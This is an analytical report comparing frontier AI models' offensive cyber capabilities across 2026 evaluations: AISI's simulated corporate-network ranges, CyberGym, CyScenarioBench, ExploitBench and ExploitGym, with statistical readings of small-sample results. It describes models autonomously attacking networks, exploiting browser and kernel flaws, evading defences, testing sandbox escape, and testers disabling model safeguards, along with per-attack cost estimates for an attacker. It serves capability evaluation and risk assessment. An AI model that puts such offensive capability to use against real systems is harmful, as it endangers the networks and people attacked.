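It is unclear which of GPT-5.5's three scores to use. The latest is three out of ten, but OpenAI went back to an earlier score of two out of ten when it compared GPT-5.5 with its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, that summer. The choice matters little because there were so few attempts.

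### Two versions of Mythos Preview

The reports in early May that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview were based on the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already replaced. The AI Security Institute did not say whether Anthropic's partners had the newer checkpoint, but Epoch AI and The Decoder reported that they did. Epoch AI said they had access from 7 April, the day of the announcement.

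If so, the partners had the stronger version of Mythos Preview more than three weeks before AISI published its comparison of GPT-5.5 with the weaker one. Epoch AI thinks people who called the two models equal may have been right, but about a different version of Mythos Preview from the one in use.

The mismatch probably arose from the timing of the tests. AISI describes its first round as pre-deployment testing, so it had to use a pre-launch version. OpenAI also gave AISI access to GPT-5.5 before release, but says one of the two checkpoints it supplied was representative of the launch model. The comparison was therefore between something close to OpenAI's finished model and an unfinished version of Anthropic's.

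Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported the six successes in May without mentioning that they came from a different checkpoint. Readers who remembered the three successes from April might have thought that the same model had done better on a second try.

### What ten attempts can show

The intervals in the table, calculated with the exact binomial method, show how uncertain the success rates are. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 56%. A model with a true rate of 56% would have a one-in-forty chance of succeeding two or fewer times in ten.

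Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, so comparing the counts directly is better. Fisher's exact test does this for small samples. Its p-value is the probability that, if the models were equally good, chance alone would split the successes at least as unevenly as the testers observed.

On 30 April, Mythos Preview had three successes and GPT-5.5 had two. That is the most even split possible with five successes, so the p-value is 1. The result is no evidence that the early Mythos Preview was better, but it doesn't show that the models were equal either. AISI would need about 300 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 20% and 30%.

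If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between the May scores of six and three would appear more than a third of the time (p ≈ 0.37). The two checkpoints of Mythos Preview also scored three and six, so the same calculation applies to them, and the results on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

The Cooling Tower results strengthen the case that the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint is better than GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview succeeded three times on that range and GPT-5.5 never did, a difference with a p-value of 0.21. Across both ranges, Mythos Preview succeeded in nine of 20 attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of 20. If the models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur about 7% of the time, allowing for one range being harder than the other.

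Pooling GPT-5.5's scores would further strengthen the evidence that Mythos Preview did better. If the one, two and three successes came from separate sets of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones six times in 30. Comparing that with Mythos Preview's six in ten gives a p-value of about 0.04. But the later figures may include some of the earlier attempts, and the three sets may not all come from the same checkpoint.

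The version of Mythos Preview used by Anthropic's partners was therefore probably better at these attacks than GPT-5.5, though not necessarily twice as good. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would have needed 40 to 50 attempts with each model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In July, AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price, 50 attempts would cost about $4,250.

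Ten attempts are still enough to find out whether a model can complete such an attack, because one success proves that it can. This may be the more important question for a government. After the first successes, AISI drew much the same conclusion about both models: each could probably attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once it had access.

### How far the unsuccessful attempts got

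The early Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also completed nearly the same number of steps on average. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an average of 22 for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder, describing AISI's chart of 30 April, put both models at around 22. Opus 4.6 averaged 16. These averages are stronger evidence that GPT-5.5 matched the early checkpoint than the count of three against two.

The averages also give a rough estimate of how far the failed attempts got. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps across its ten attempts, 96 of them in its three successes, so its seven failures averaged just under 18 steps. If GPT-5.5 also averaged 22 steps per attempt, its eight failures averaged between 19 and 20. That difference is too small to mean much, since the figure for GPT-5.5 is approximate.

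Averages are also imperfect because the steps are not equally hard. Moving from step 10 to step 15 may be a smaller achievement than getting past step 16. If most models get stuck at the same step, their averages will be close together just below it, even if some came much closer than others to completing it. AISI also cautions that a model may stall either because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it cannot keep a long plan going. The charts show each model's lowest and highest attempts but not those in between, so outsiders cannot calculate a proper margin of error.

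Some averages for older models also rest on fewer attempts. Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each had ten attempts at the full 100 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only five at that length, though AISI ran 15 attempts up to ten million tokens.

### What more tokens bought

Both models were still making progress when they reached the token limit, so their scores are success rates for that amount of computing. A different limit could change the gap between the models or even reverse their order.

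Extra tokens help some models much more than others. On AISI's charts, the line for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, flattens early, while the lines for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Extra tokens may help an inefficient model get through a step but may do nothing for one that lacks a necessary skill.

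The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. In May, The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At five times $85, a full attempt would cost about $425. With a 60% success rate, an attacker would spend about $700 on average per completed attack, or less if successful attempts ended early.

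### Networks without defenders

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real network because it has no defenders, no penalty for raising alarms, and gives the attacker access at the start. It is also smaller and simpler than most companies' networks, and AISI's designers built in a route to the target, which a real network may not have.

These conditions were the same for both models, so they do not obviously favour either one, but they affect how much a difference in success rates matters. If the true rates were 60% for Mythos Preview and 30% for GPT-5.5, an attacker who could try five times without being noticed would succeed at least once about 99% of the time with Mythos Preview and 83% with GPT-5.5. If the first failed attempt alerted the defenders, the attacker's chance of success would be 60% with Mythos Preview and 30% with GPT-5.5. The more reliable model therefore has its largest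 advantage on networks where a failed attempt alerts the defenders, and AISI had not yet simulated such networks.

Active defences could also change the ranking, because a model that does well by trying many things quickly may do badly when it is penalised for setting off alarms. The published results do not show which of the two models was more likely to set off alarms.

AISI has since tested models on Doing Life, a 23-step range with a somewhat better protected network. Every machine runs antivirus software, and older, less secure network protocols are switched off. AISI considers it about as difficult as The Last Ones. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol finished the range, but GPT-5.5 reached step 21 in one of ten attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in three. GPT-5.6 Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, so it is very unlikely that it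 failed to complete Doing Life through bad luck alone. The extra protection may have stopped it, or one step near the end may be especially hard.

Other evidence suggests that evading defences remains a weak point for these models. The security company Irregular tests evasion separately, and GPT-5.5 succeeded 54% of the time on average. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model from two generations later, scored 52% on evasion and 100% on simulated network attacks. It reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

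### Later models

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had models that completed The Last Ones in most attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in seven of ten attempts, compared with the two of ten that OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5. With ten attempts per model, even a difference that large has a p-value of about 0.07.

Anthropic's summer models did about as well as OpenAI's on The Last Ones. *It was in the system card*, a blog post by onyxdigital, summarises the AISI findings in Anthropic's July system card for Claude Opus 5. An early checkpoint of Opus 5 completed the range in eight of ten attempts, again with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI considered this comparable to both Mythos Preview and its successor, Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's seven out of ten falls between Mythos Preview's six and Opus 5's eight.

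CAISI (2026), the American government's testing centre, published further results with AISI in July and updated them in August. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps, and the two best scores were seven and six out of ten. The testers switched off these models' safeguards to reduce refusals. They did not name the models, but the score of seven matches GPT-5.6 Sol's, and the newer Mythos Preview had scored six.

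That assessment focused on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, the same result that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.5 three months earlier. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, about five fewer than GPT-5.5 and close to the 16 of Opus 4.6. These averages suggest that it was weaker than GPT-5.5.

Moonshot AI planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. CAISI pointed out that the ability to complete The Last Ones was no longer limited to a small set of models.

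The range is also becoming less useful for comparing the best models. A model that succeeds in eight of ten attempts can gain at most two more successes, and with only ten attempts, a difference that small could be luck. In May, AISI said it was building harder ranges and adding active defences. Its later report on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra is named after a different test, Zero Energy.

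## What did the tests cited by the companies show?

AISI gave both companies' models the same tests, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly tested their own. Buntz (2026) pointed out in *How OpenAI’s recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic’s gated Claude Mythos* that neither company's system card compares the two models. Apart from AISI's results and the exploit-writing benchmarks, only two of the companies' cybersecurity tests have scores for both models. Mythos Preview scored higher on both, but the margins were too small to show that it was better.

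### CyberGym in April and May

CyberGym tests whether a model can trigger 1,507 known vulnerabilities from written descriptions. In April, Anthropic reported a score of 83% for Mythos Preview, from one attempt at each task. OpenAI reported 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Released | CyberGym score | Tasks passed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 83.1% | 1,252 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 81.8% | 1,233 |
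| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | 7 May | 81.9% | 1,234 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 83.8% | 1,263 |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | 22 June | 85.6% | 1,290 |

The more precise figure of 83.1% for Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic's system card for the model's successor, Mythos 5. That score puts Mythos Preview about 20 tasks ahead of GPT-5.5. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

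GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview nearly tied on CyberGym, and in one respect this comparison is better than AISI's first one. AISI tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, whereas Anthropic used the final version for its own evaluations unless it stated otherwise.

GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, while the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 81.9%, as SiliconANGLE reported the day after its release. The two scores are easy to mix up because OpenAI left out the preview's score when it later announced the full GPT-5.5-Cyber and compared it with GPT-5.5.

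### The contest in June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June as an upgrade to Mythos Preview and claimed the new model had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world. On CyberGym, Mythos 5 passed only about 11 more tasks than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic called the two results comparable.

Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) introduced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI now described the May release as a "permissive-only preview" and the new model as both more capable and more permissive. The new model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, the highest score OpenAI had measured from a single model. That was 3.7 points above the preview, a gain of about 56 tasks, which is hard to attribute to chance. The May preview and the June release should therefore count as two different models, despite sharing a name.

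The lead over Mythos 5, 1.8 percentage points or about 27 vulnerabilities, is less certain. The standard error of a score, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* on *n* tasks. It is 0.95 points for Mythos 5 and 0.90 for GPT-5.5-Cyber. For the difference between two independent samples, the standard error is √(0.95² + 0.90²), or about 1.3 points. The lead is therefore roughly 1.4 standard errors. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in six.

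This calculation probably understates the evidence for OpenAI's lead, because the samples were not independent. Both models attempted the same 1,507 tasks, and a task that is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. The significance of the lead therefore depends on how many tasks one model passed and the other failed. If the models' results were unrelated, there would be about 390 such tasks. If there were fewer than about 190, a lead of 27 would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Checking this would require task-by-task results, which neither company included in its announcement.

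The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI says new GPT-5.5-Cyber outperforms Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity benchmark*, was accurate because it referred to a single benchmark. The article also reported that OpenAI said its model led on all the key benchmarks. But The Decoder's table has no Mythos 5 score for two of the three tests. These are ExploitGym, which tests exploit writing, and SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in complex software and prove that they are real. On SEC-bench Pro, the new GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 69.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 63.1%, which shows an improvement over OpenAI's own model but doesn't allow a comparison with Anthropic's.

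### Why CyberGym could no longer separate the models

By June, Epoch AI considered CyberGym essentially saturated. It thought the real maximum score was even lower than its estimate of 95%, because the instructions do not make it very clear that the model must trigger the flaw described and no other, and because the best models could nearly always crash the program somehow.

Anthropic's figures support this. Mythos Preview produced some kind of crash in 97.1% of tasks, and Mythos 5 in 99.4%. Mythos Preview failed about 255 tasks. In about 210 of those, it crashed the program but not in a way that counted, and in about 44 it produced no crash. Mythos 5 produced no crash in nine tasks. So in most of the failures, the model hit the wrong flaw, misread what the task required or ran into a faulty task.

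Some passes may also have been wrongly counted. Ding and Wu judged that about 7% of GLM-5.3's passes had hit something other than the intended flaw. If the rate were similar for Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, it would affect nearly 90 passes for each model, more than three times the difference between their pass totals.

Epoch AI thinks this saturation helps explain why people saw the two models as equals in the spring. If so, the CyberGym results are weak evidence that the models were equal.

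### CyScenarioBench

Scores on the other shared test, CyScenarioBench, were well below the maximum. According to *CyScenarioBench*, Irregular built the test because models often do well on separate tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in order or recover from their own mistakes. Each scenario is a complete operation with several phases. Irregular bases the scenarios on attack trees, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker could take to a goal.

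GPT-5.5 completed 26% of its attempts on average and solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once, according to its system card. Epoch AI gives 29.2% for Mythos Preview, from figures that Anthropic published in June. The other scores show how far ahead of most models these two were:

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
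| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 0% |

Mythos Preview's lead of 3.2 points means little because there were only 11 scenarios. Each is worth about nine points, so a difference of about 35 percentage points in the models' success rates on one scenario would account for the whole gap. GPT-5.5's average is also uncertain. It had no successes on four scenarios, and even if it had the same success rate on each of the other seven, its average would have a standard error of about six points as an estimate of its success rate across all the attacks that Irregular might have chosen.

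GPT-5.5 solved only two more scenarios than GPT-5.4, which had solved five, but its average success rate was nearly three times as high. If Irregular gave every scenario the same number of attempts, GPT-5.5 succeeded about 41% of the time on the scenarios it could solve, compared with about 20% for GPT-5.4. On AISI's expert CTF tasks, by contrast, GPT-5.5 could solve more tasks than GPT-5.4 but was hardly more reliable on them. Reliability may matter more in long operations, where one mistake can ruin the attempt. The average cost of a success also fell by a factor of 2.7.

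When Epoch AI asked, Irregular confirmed that the different companies' scores were comparable. But a later Anthropic page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, for a model released in November, states in a note under the results that each lab's scores are based on unique tasks. Perhaps Irregular gives each company different scenarios of similar difficulty, or perhaps it changed the test after June. If the scenarios already differed in the spring, the scores would be comparable only as far as Irregular had matched their difficulty, and a slightly harder set could easily lower a model's score by three points.

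The scores on that page are far higher, at 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Irregular has since introduced a benchmark in which models attack real systems with their normal defences in place. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that models are saturating many of the established tests.

### Tests that only OpenAI ran

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on public CTF challenges that its in-house expert had rated as professional level. The model had 16 attempts at each challenge, from which OpenAI calculated pass@12, the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. GPT-5.5 scored at or near the maximum. A model can score high on this measure while failing most of its attempts. With a 20% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it would have about a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12.

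CVE-Bench is a stricter test of consistency because the score is pass@1, the success rate on a single try, averaged over three attempts. It consists of 40 web applications with real vulnerabilities, but OpenAI could run only 34 of them because of technical problems. OpenAI gave the model a general goal but no source code or description of the flaw, so the model had to probe each application from outside. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than its predecessors, on vulnerabilities that OpenAI's experts considered relatively straightforward.

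OpenAI's 15 internal cyber ranges are closer to AISI's tests. GPT-5.5 passed 14 of them, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for the older GPT-5.3-Codex. In the one it failed, the model had to forge a trusted security certificate and redirect network traffic to steal a key. OpenAI attributed the improvement to GPT-5.5's persistence.

A model passes one of these ranges if it succeeds in just one of 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time would pass about 81% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would almost always pass. On AISI's corporate network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in one in ten attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in six in ten, and both would pass under OpenAI's rule. Results can also be erratic when success rates are low. GPT-5.3-Codex passed a firewall-evasion range that the newer GPT-5.4 failed, and GPT-5.5 then passed it.

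VulnLMP was the hardest of OpenAI's tests. GPT-5.5 had to look for vulnerabilities in widely used, well-defended software, including web browsers, and turn them into exploits. OpenAI gave it a lot of computing power and software that could pursue many lines of investigation at once. People supervised and redirected the work, which lasted days. A crash counted only as a lead until a separate system confirmed that an attacker could exploit it.

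GPT-5.5 found plausible memory flaws and in some cases gained limited control, such as being able to read or change protected memory. But it produced no full exploit chain, the series of steps that takes an attacker from the first flaw to control of the system. OpenAI identified judgement as the main bottleneck. The model searched widely enough but was poor at deciding which leads deserved more work and at turning crashes into something useful. OpenAI gave this failure as one reason for rating GPT-5.5 "High" rather than "Critical".

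Outside testers gave mixed opinions in the same system card. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on CTFs and a test of vulnerability discovery, but its experts saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex when they worked with the model themselves. On tasks that test one skill at a time, Irregular reported success rates of 98% for simulated network attacks and 92% for vulnerability research and exploitation. But in *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular warned against treating these results as a measure of how well the model would do in real attacks.

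### Tests that only Anthropic ran

Cybench is a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from four competitions. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of them, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts, according to its system card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has no Cybench score. Anthropic already considered the test too easy to be informative, and it dropped Cybench from the system card for Mythos 5.

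Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser was much harder. The model received 50 groups of crashes that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It had to choose one and turn it into an exploit that could read and copy a secret file. According to Anthropic's June figure, Mythos Preview produced a working exploit in 70.8% of 250 attempts. In earlier work on the same flaws, Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

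Nearly all of the roughly 177 successful exploits relied on the same two bugs, whichever group of crashes the model had started from. Anthropic ran the test again without those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it could exploit four different bugs, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

The Firefox test was very different from VulnLMP, where GPT-5.5 failed, so the two results don't show that Mythos Preview is far stronger. Mythos Preview started with known crashes and attacked only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack. GPT-5.5 had to find the flaws itself, in software with the standard defences on. Mythos Preview also struggled in a test more like VulnLMP. When an outside group tested whether an early version could escape from sandboxes, the model found no new way out of one that was properly configured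 and up to date.

In June, Anthropic added results from a private test based on OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for automatically testing open-source software. The model gets a way to send inputs to a program but no hint about where a flaw might be. Mythos Preview caused a memory-related crash in 76.7% of about 830 targets and gained some ability to write to memory in 31.1%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 61.5% and 18.2%. This test measures unaided discovery better than CyberGym does, but Anthropic reported no score for GPT-5.5.

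### How much the set-up can change a score

Even on a shared benchmark, each company chooses its own scaffold and time limits. Buntz illustrates how this can affect scores with Terminal-Bench, a test of general command-line work. On version 2.0, Mythos Preview scored 82%, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% with OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview scored 92.1% on a corrected version with a four-hour time limit, but GPT-5.5 had no score on that version. A reader comparing GPT-5.5's score with the two Mythos Preview scores could therefore find either a near tie or a 9.4-point lead for Mythos Preview.

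Opus 4.6's score on CyberGym also changed, from 67% in Anthropic's April system card to a revised figure of 74% that Epoch AI later used. That seven-point change is more than five times the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

For its CyberGym run, Anthropic turned off Mythos Preview's usual thinking mode and gave the model a tool for reasoning between steps, but its account of the run doesn't include a token limit. OpenAI's June announcement doesn't include one either. AISI's tests suggest that longer attempts could have raised either model's score by a few points.

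Marking schemes can also favour one style of answer. In August, OpenAI reported that a later model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, had scored below the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding serious vulnerabilities. Marks depended partly on the quality of the written reports, and OpenAI thought GPT-5.6-Cyber had lost points because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed.

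## Which model was better at writing working exploits?

Mythos Preview was clearly better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, when V8's usual defences were on. Its lead was much smaller on a wider range of targets with defences off. Most of the evidence comes from two academic benchmarks published in May 2026, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Neither research team tested GPT-5.5-Cyber, but OpenAI later published an ExploitGym score for the full version it released in June.

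### ExploitBench: one hard target with its defences on

Lee and Brumley gave each model three attempts at each of 41 flaws in V8, with up to 300 turns per attempt. A model got credit for any capability it demonstrated in at least one attempt. The table shows the number of flaws on which each model reached each of the main levels of the 16-step ladder. The last column is for GPT-5.5 working in OpenAI's Codex.

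| Level | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 31 |
| Gained control over memory inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 20 |
| Gained control over memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Ran code of its own choice | 18 | 0 | 1 |
| Average cost per attempt | $204 | $51 | $10 |

Mythos Preview reached the top of the ladder on 18 flaws, while GPT-5.5 did so on one, and only in Codex. Mythos Preview also succeeded on that one, so it was ahead on 17 flaws and behind on none. If the two models were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about one time in 65,000.

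GPT-5.5 usually got stuck at the sandbox, and a higher turn limit would probably not have helped. Mythos Preview typically needed 110 to 200 turns to run its own code, and Lee and Brumley found that the other models stalled at many different points in their 300 turns, not mainly at the end.

In a second version of the test, software reminded the models to submit their work if they had gone 50 turns without doing so, to continue if they stopped early, and to consolidate once they had used three-quarters of their turns. These reminders were automatic, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* called them human hints. They helped GPT-5.5 gain control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but it still never ran its own code. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws, two fewer than in the first version. Across both versions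 it succeeded on 21, according to Anthropic's Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*.

Sources differ slightly on GPT-5.5's result. Bugcrowd, a security company affiliated with Brumley, reports that the model ran its own code on two flaws, but the paper reports one. The benchmark's website may include a later run. Bugcrowd also wrote that GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox on about half of the flaws. The paper reports that it did so on at most two, so Bugcrowd may have meant the 22 flaws on which the model gained some control inside the sandbox.

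It is also unclear who ran the tests of Mythos Preview. According to Cheng and colleagues, Anthropic ran them and sent the records to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley wrote that Anthropic paid for the use of its models but was not involved in the measurements. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the published transcripts cover only the public models. However, the random values in the grading software make it hard to inflate a score, for instance by copying an address from an old write-up.

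GPT-5.5 may have been at a disadvantage because Lee and Brumley used it through OpenAI's general service, which filters security requests. It reached the faulty code in 121 of 123 attempts, so the filters did not block it outright, but they could have interrupted some of the later work. A more permissive model such as GPT-5.5-Cyber might have done better.

All 41 flaws are public, so a model could have learned about them in training. Lee and Brumley could not rule this out, but one case suggests that Mythos Preview did more than recall its training data. It carried out a plan that Lee had once discussed privately with the person who wrote an earlier exploit for the same flaw. The two had dismissed it as too complex, and Lee knew of no public information about it.

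In Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark*, Brumley cautioned that results for Chrome, a complex program that experts have audited for years, would not necessarily carry over to web applications.

### ExploitGym: many targets, mostly with defences off

Wang and colleagues gave each model one two-hour attempt at exploiting each of the 898 flaws in their test set. The standard defences and both companies' filters on security requests were off. An attempt succeeded only if the model captured the flag through the intended flaw.

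| Result | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520 flaws) | 107 | 71 |
| V8 (185 flaws) | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel (193 flaws) | 12 | 22 |
| All successes (898 flaws) | 157 | 120 |
| Flags captured through any flaw | 226 | 210 |
| Successes repeated with defences on | 45 | 21 |

Mythos Preview's overall lead is very unlikely to be luck. There were 91 flaws that both models exploited. Mythos Preview alone exploited another 66, and GPT-5.5 alone exploited another 29. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

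But Mythos Preview's lead is small if every captured flag counts, at 226 flags to 210. These totals include flags that the models captured by exploiting a different flaw from the one they were supposed to use, 90 for GPT-5.5 and 69 for Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues excluded those flags because they wanted to compare the models on the same flaws, and because a defender often needs to know how dangerous a particular flaw is, though an attacker would not usually care which flaw worked.

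GPT-5.5 was also ahead on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes to 12. Wang and colleagues consider success there an especially important sign of advanced ability, partly because the kernel's memory is hard to predict and its crashes reveal little. But the numbers are small, and if the two sets of results were unrelated, equally good models would differ by that much about one time in ten. Cheng and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview was one of only two models that could often exploit the kernel, but they did not mention in their text that the other model had done better.

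Wang and colleagues then switched on the standard defences and reran the tasks that each model had solved. Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of its 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. On V8, Mythos Preview led by 17 to 3, a pattern similar to ExploitBench's. OpenAI's filters were off in this experiment, so they are unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5.5's poor result in ExploitBench. On the kernel, GPT-5.5 stayed ahead by 8 to 3.

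Academics designed the benchmark, but the paper's authors include employees of both companies. Anthropic ran the attempts with Mythos Preview, and the conditions were not identical. Wang and colleagues write that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues write that all models had the same prompts. If it did receive the file, the extra instructions may have helped.

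The two models' exploits were also judged differently. For GPT-5.5, two AI judges, one based on an OpenAI model and one on an Anthropic model, decided whether each exploit used the intended flaw, and people settled disagreements. For Mythos Preview, the Anthropic judge decided alone. Experts checked both judges on 58 attempts, 28 of which had used some other flaw. The OpenAI judge made no mistakes, but the Anthropic judge wrongly accepted two of those 28. At that error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong, far fewer than its lead of 37.

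The time limit also affected the scores. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it kept solving tasks well past the two-hour mark. They did not run the six-hour test on GPT-5.5 because of the cost, so their results don't show which model would gain more from extra time.

### The score for the full GPT-5.5-Cyber

In June, OpenAI reported that the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 25.95% for GPT-5.5. These figures correspond to 355 and 233 of the 898 tasks.

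Mythos Preview's 157 successes in the academic test amount to only 17.5%, but OpenAI cannot have used the same conditions, because GPT-5.5 scored 13.4% in that test, about half of what OpenAI reported for the same model. OpenAI's announcement does not give the time limit, the number of attempts or the rule for counting a success.

A longer time limit does not seem to be the whole explanation. In a July report on OpenAI's next model, Forkast gave GPT-5.5's score as 15.1% with six hours per task. OpenAI may instead have counted every captured flag. GPT-5.5 captured flags in 23.4% of the academic tasks, which is much closer to OpenAI's 25.95%. By that measure, Mythos Preview would have scored 25.2%.

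If OpenAI tested both of its models in the same way, the full GPT-5.5-Cyber solved about one and a half times as many tasks as GPT-5.5. At the same ratio, it would have about 180 successes under the academic conditions, more than Mythos Preview's 157. This estimate is speculative because the ratio may differ under those conditions, but it suggests that OpenAI may have caught up on this benchmark by late June. It is not evidence about the May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

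### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one scale. On that scale, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI adapted the method from its general index of AI capabilities. The basic idea is to estimate an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark at the same time. A model's expected score is

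1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. This makes it possible to compare two models that have not taken all the same tests, as long as enough other models link the tests together.

How far each model is ahead of the trend depends on its release date. A model on the trend line would reach GPT-5.5's level in late July 2026 and Mythos Preview's in early November, so the two models are about three and a half months apart.

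These estimates are very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. The intervals overlap between 3 and 5 months, but for the models to be equally far ahead of the trend, Mythos Preview would have to be near the bottom of its range and GPT-5.5 near the top of its own. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 93% chance that Mythos Preview was further ahead. The true figure may be higher, because an error in the trend line would shift both models in the same direction.

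The index also depends on Epoch AI's estimates of the highest achievable scores. Epoch AI capped ExploitGym at 65% because many of the flaws probably cannot lead to code execution, and found that any cap of 50% or more gave similar results. The cap could matter more for CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger known flaws and on which the two models nearly tied.

A lower cap on CyberGym scores would make the same small difference in scores look like a much larger difference in ability. With Epoch AI's cap of 95%, Mythos Preview's score is 87.5% of the maximum and GPT-5.5's is 86.1%, so Mythos Preview's odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) are 13% higher. With a cap of 86%, its odds would be 47% higher.

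Epoch AI's index excludes the newer Mythos Preview's three successful attacks on Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial network, because AISI had not published the average number of steps. Including them would probably have increased Mythos Preview's lead. Mythos Preview also has no scores on the tests that only OpenAI ran.

One score that Epoch AI did include looks unreliable. SCONE-bench is an Anthropic test in which models try to steal money from smart contracts, programs that manage funds on a blockchain. Epoch AI describes it as a set of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100%, based on a remark by Cheng and colleagues that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. But Cheng and colleagues had used a new version with only 12 contracts and allowed eight attempts at each. Solving all 12 is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Epoch AI attributes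 much of Mythos Preview's jump to four sources, including SCONE-bench, so this score could have affected the estimate of 7 months.

Later results are consistent with Mythos Preview having a lead of a few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, compared with 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5, according to OpenAI's comparison table as reported in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity*. GPT-5.5 scored 47.9%, according to Forkast.

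### XBOW's tests on websites

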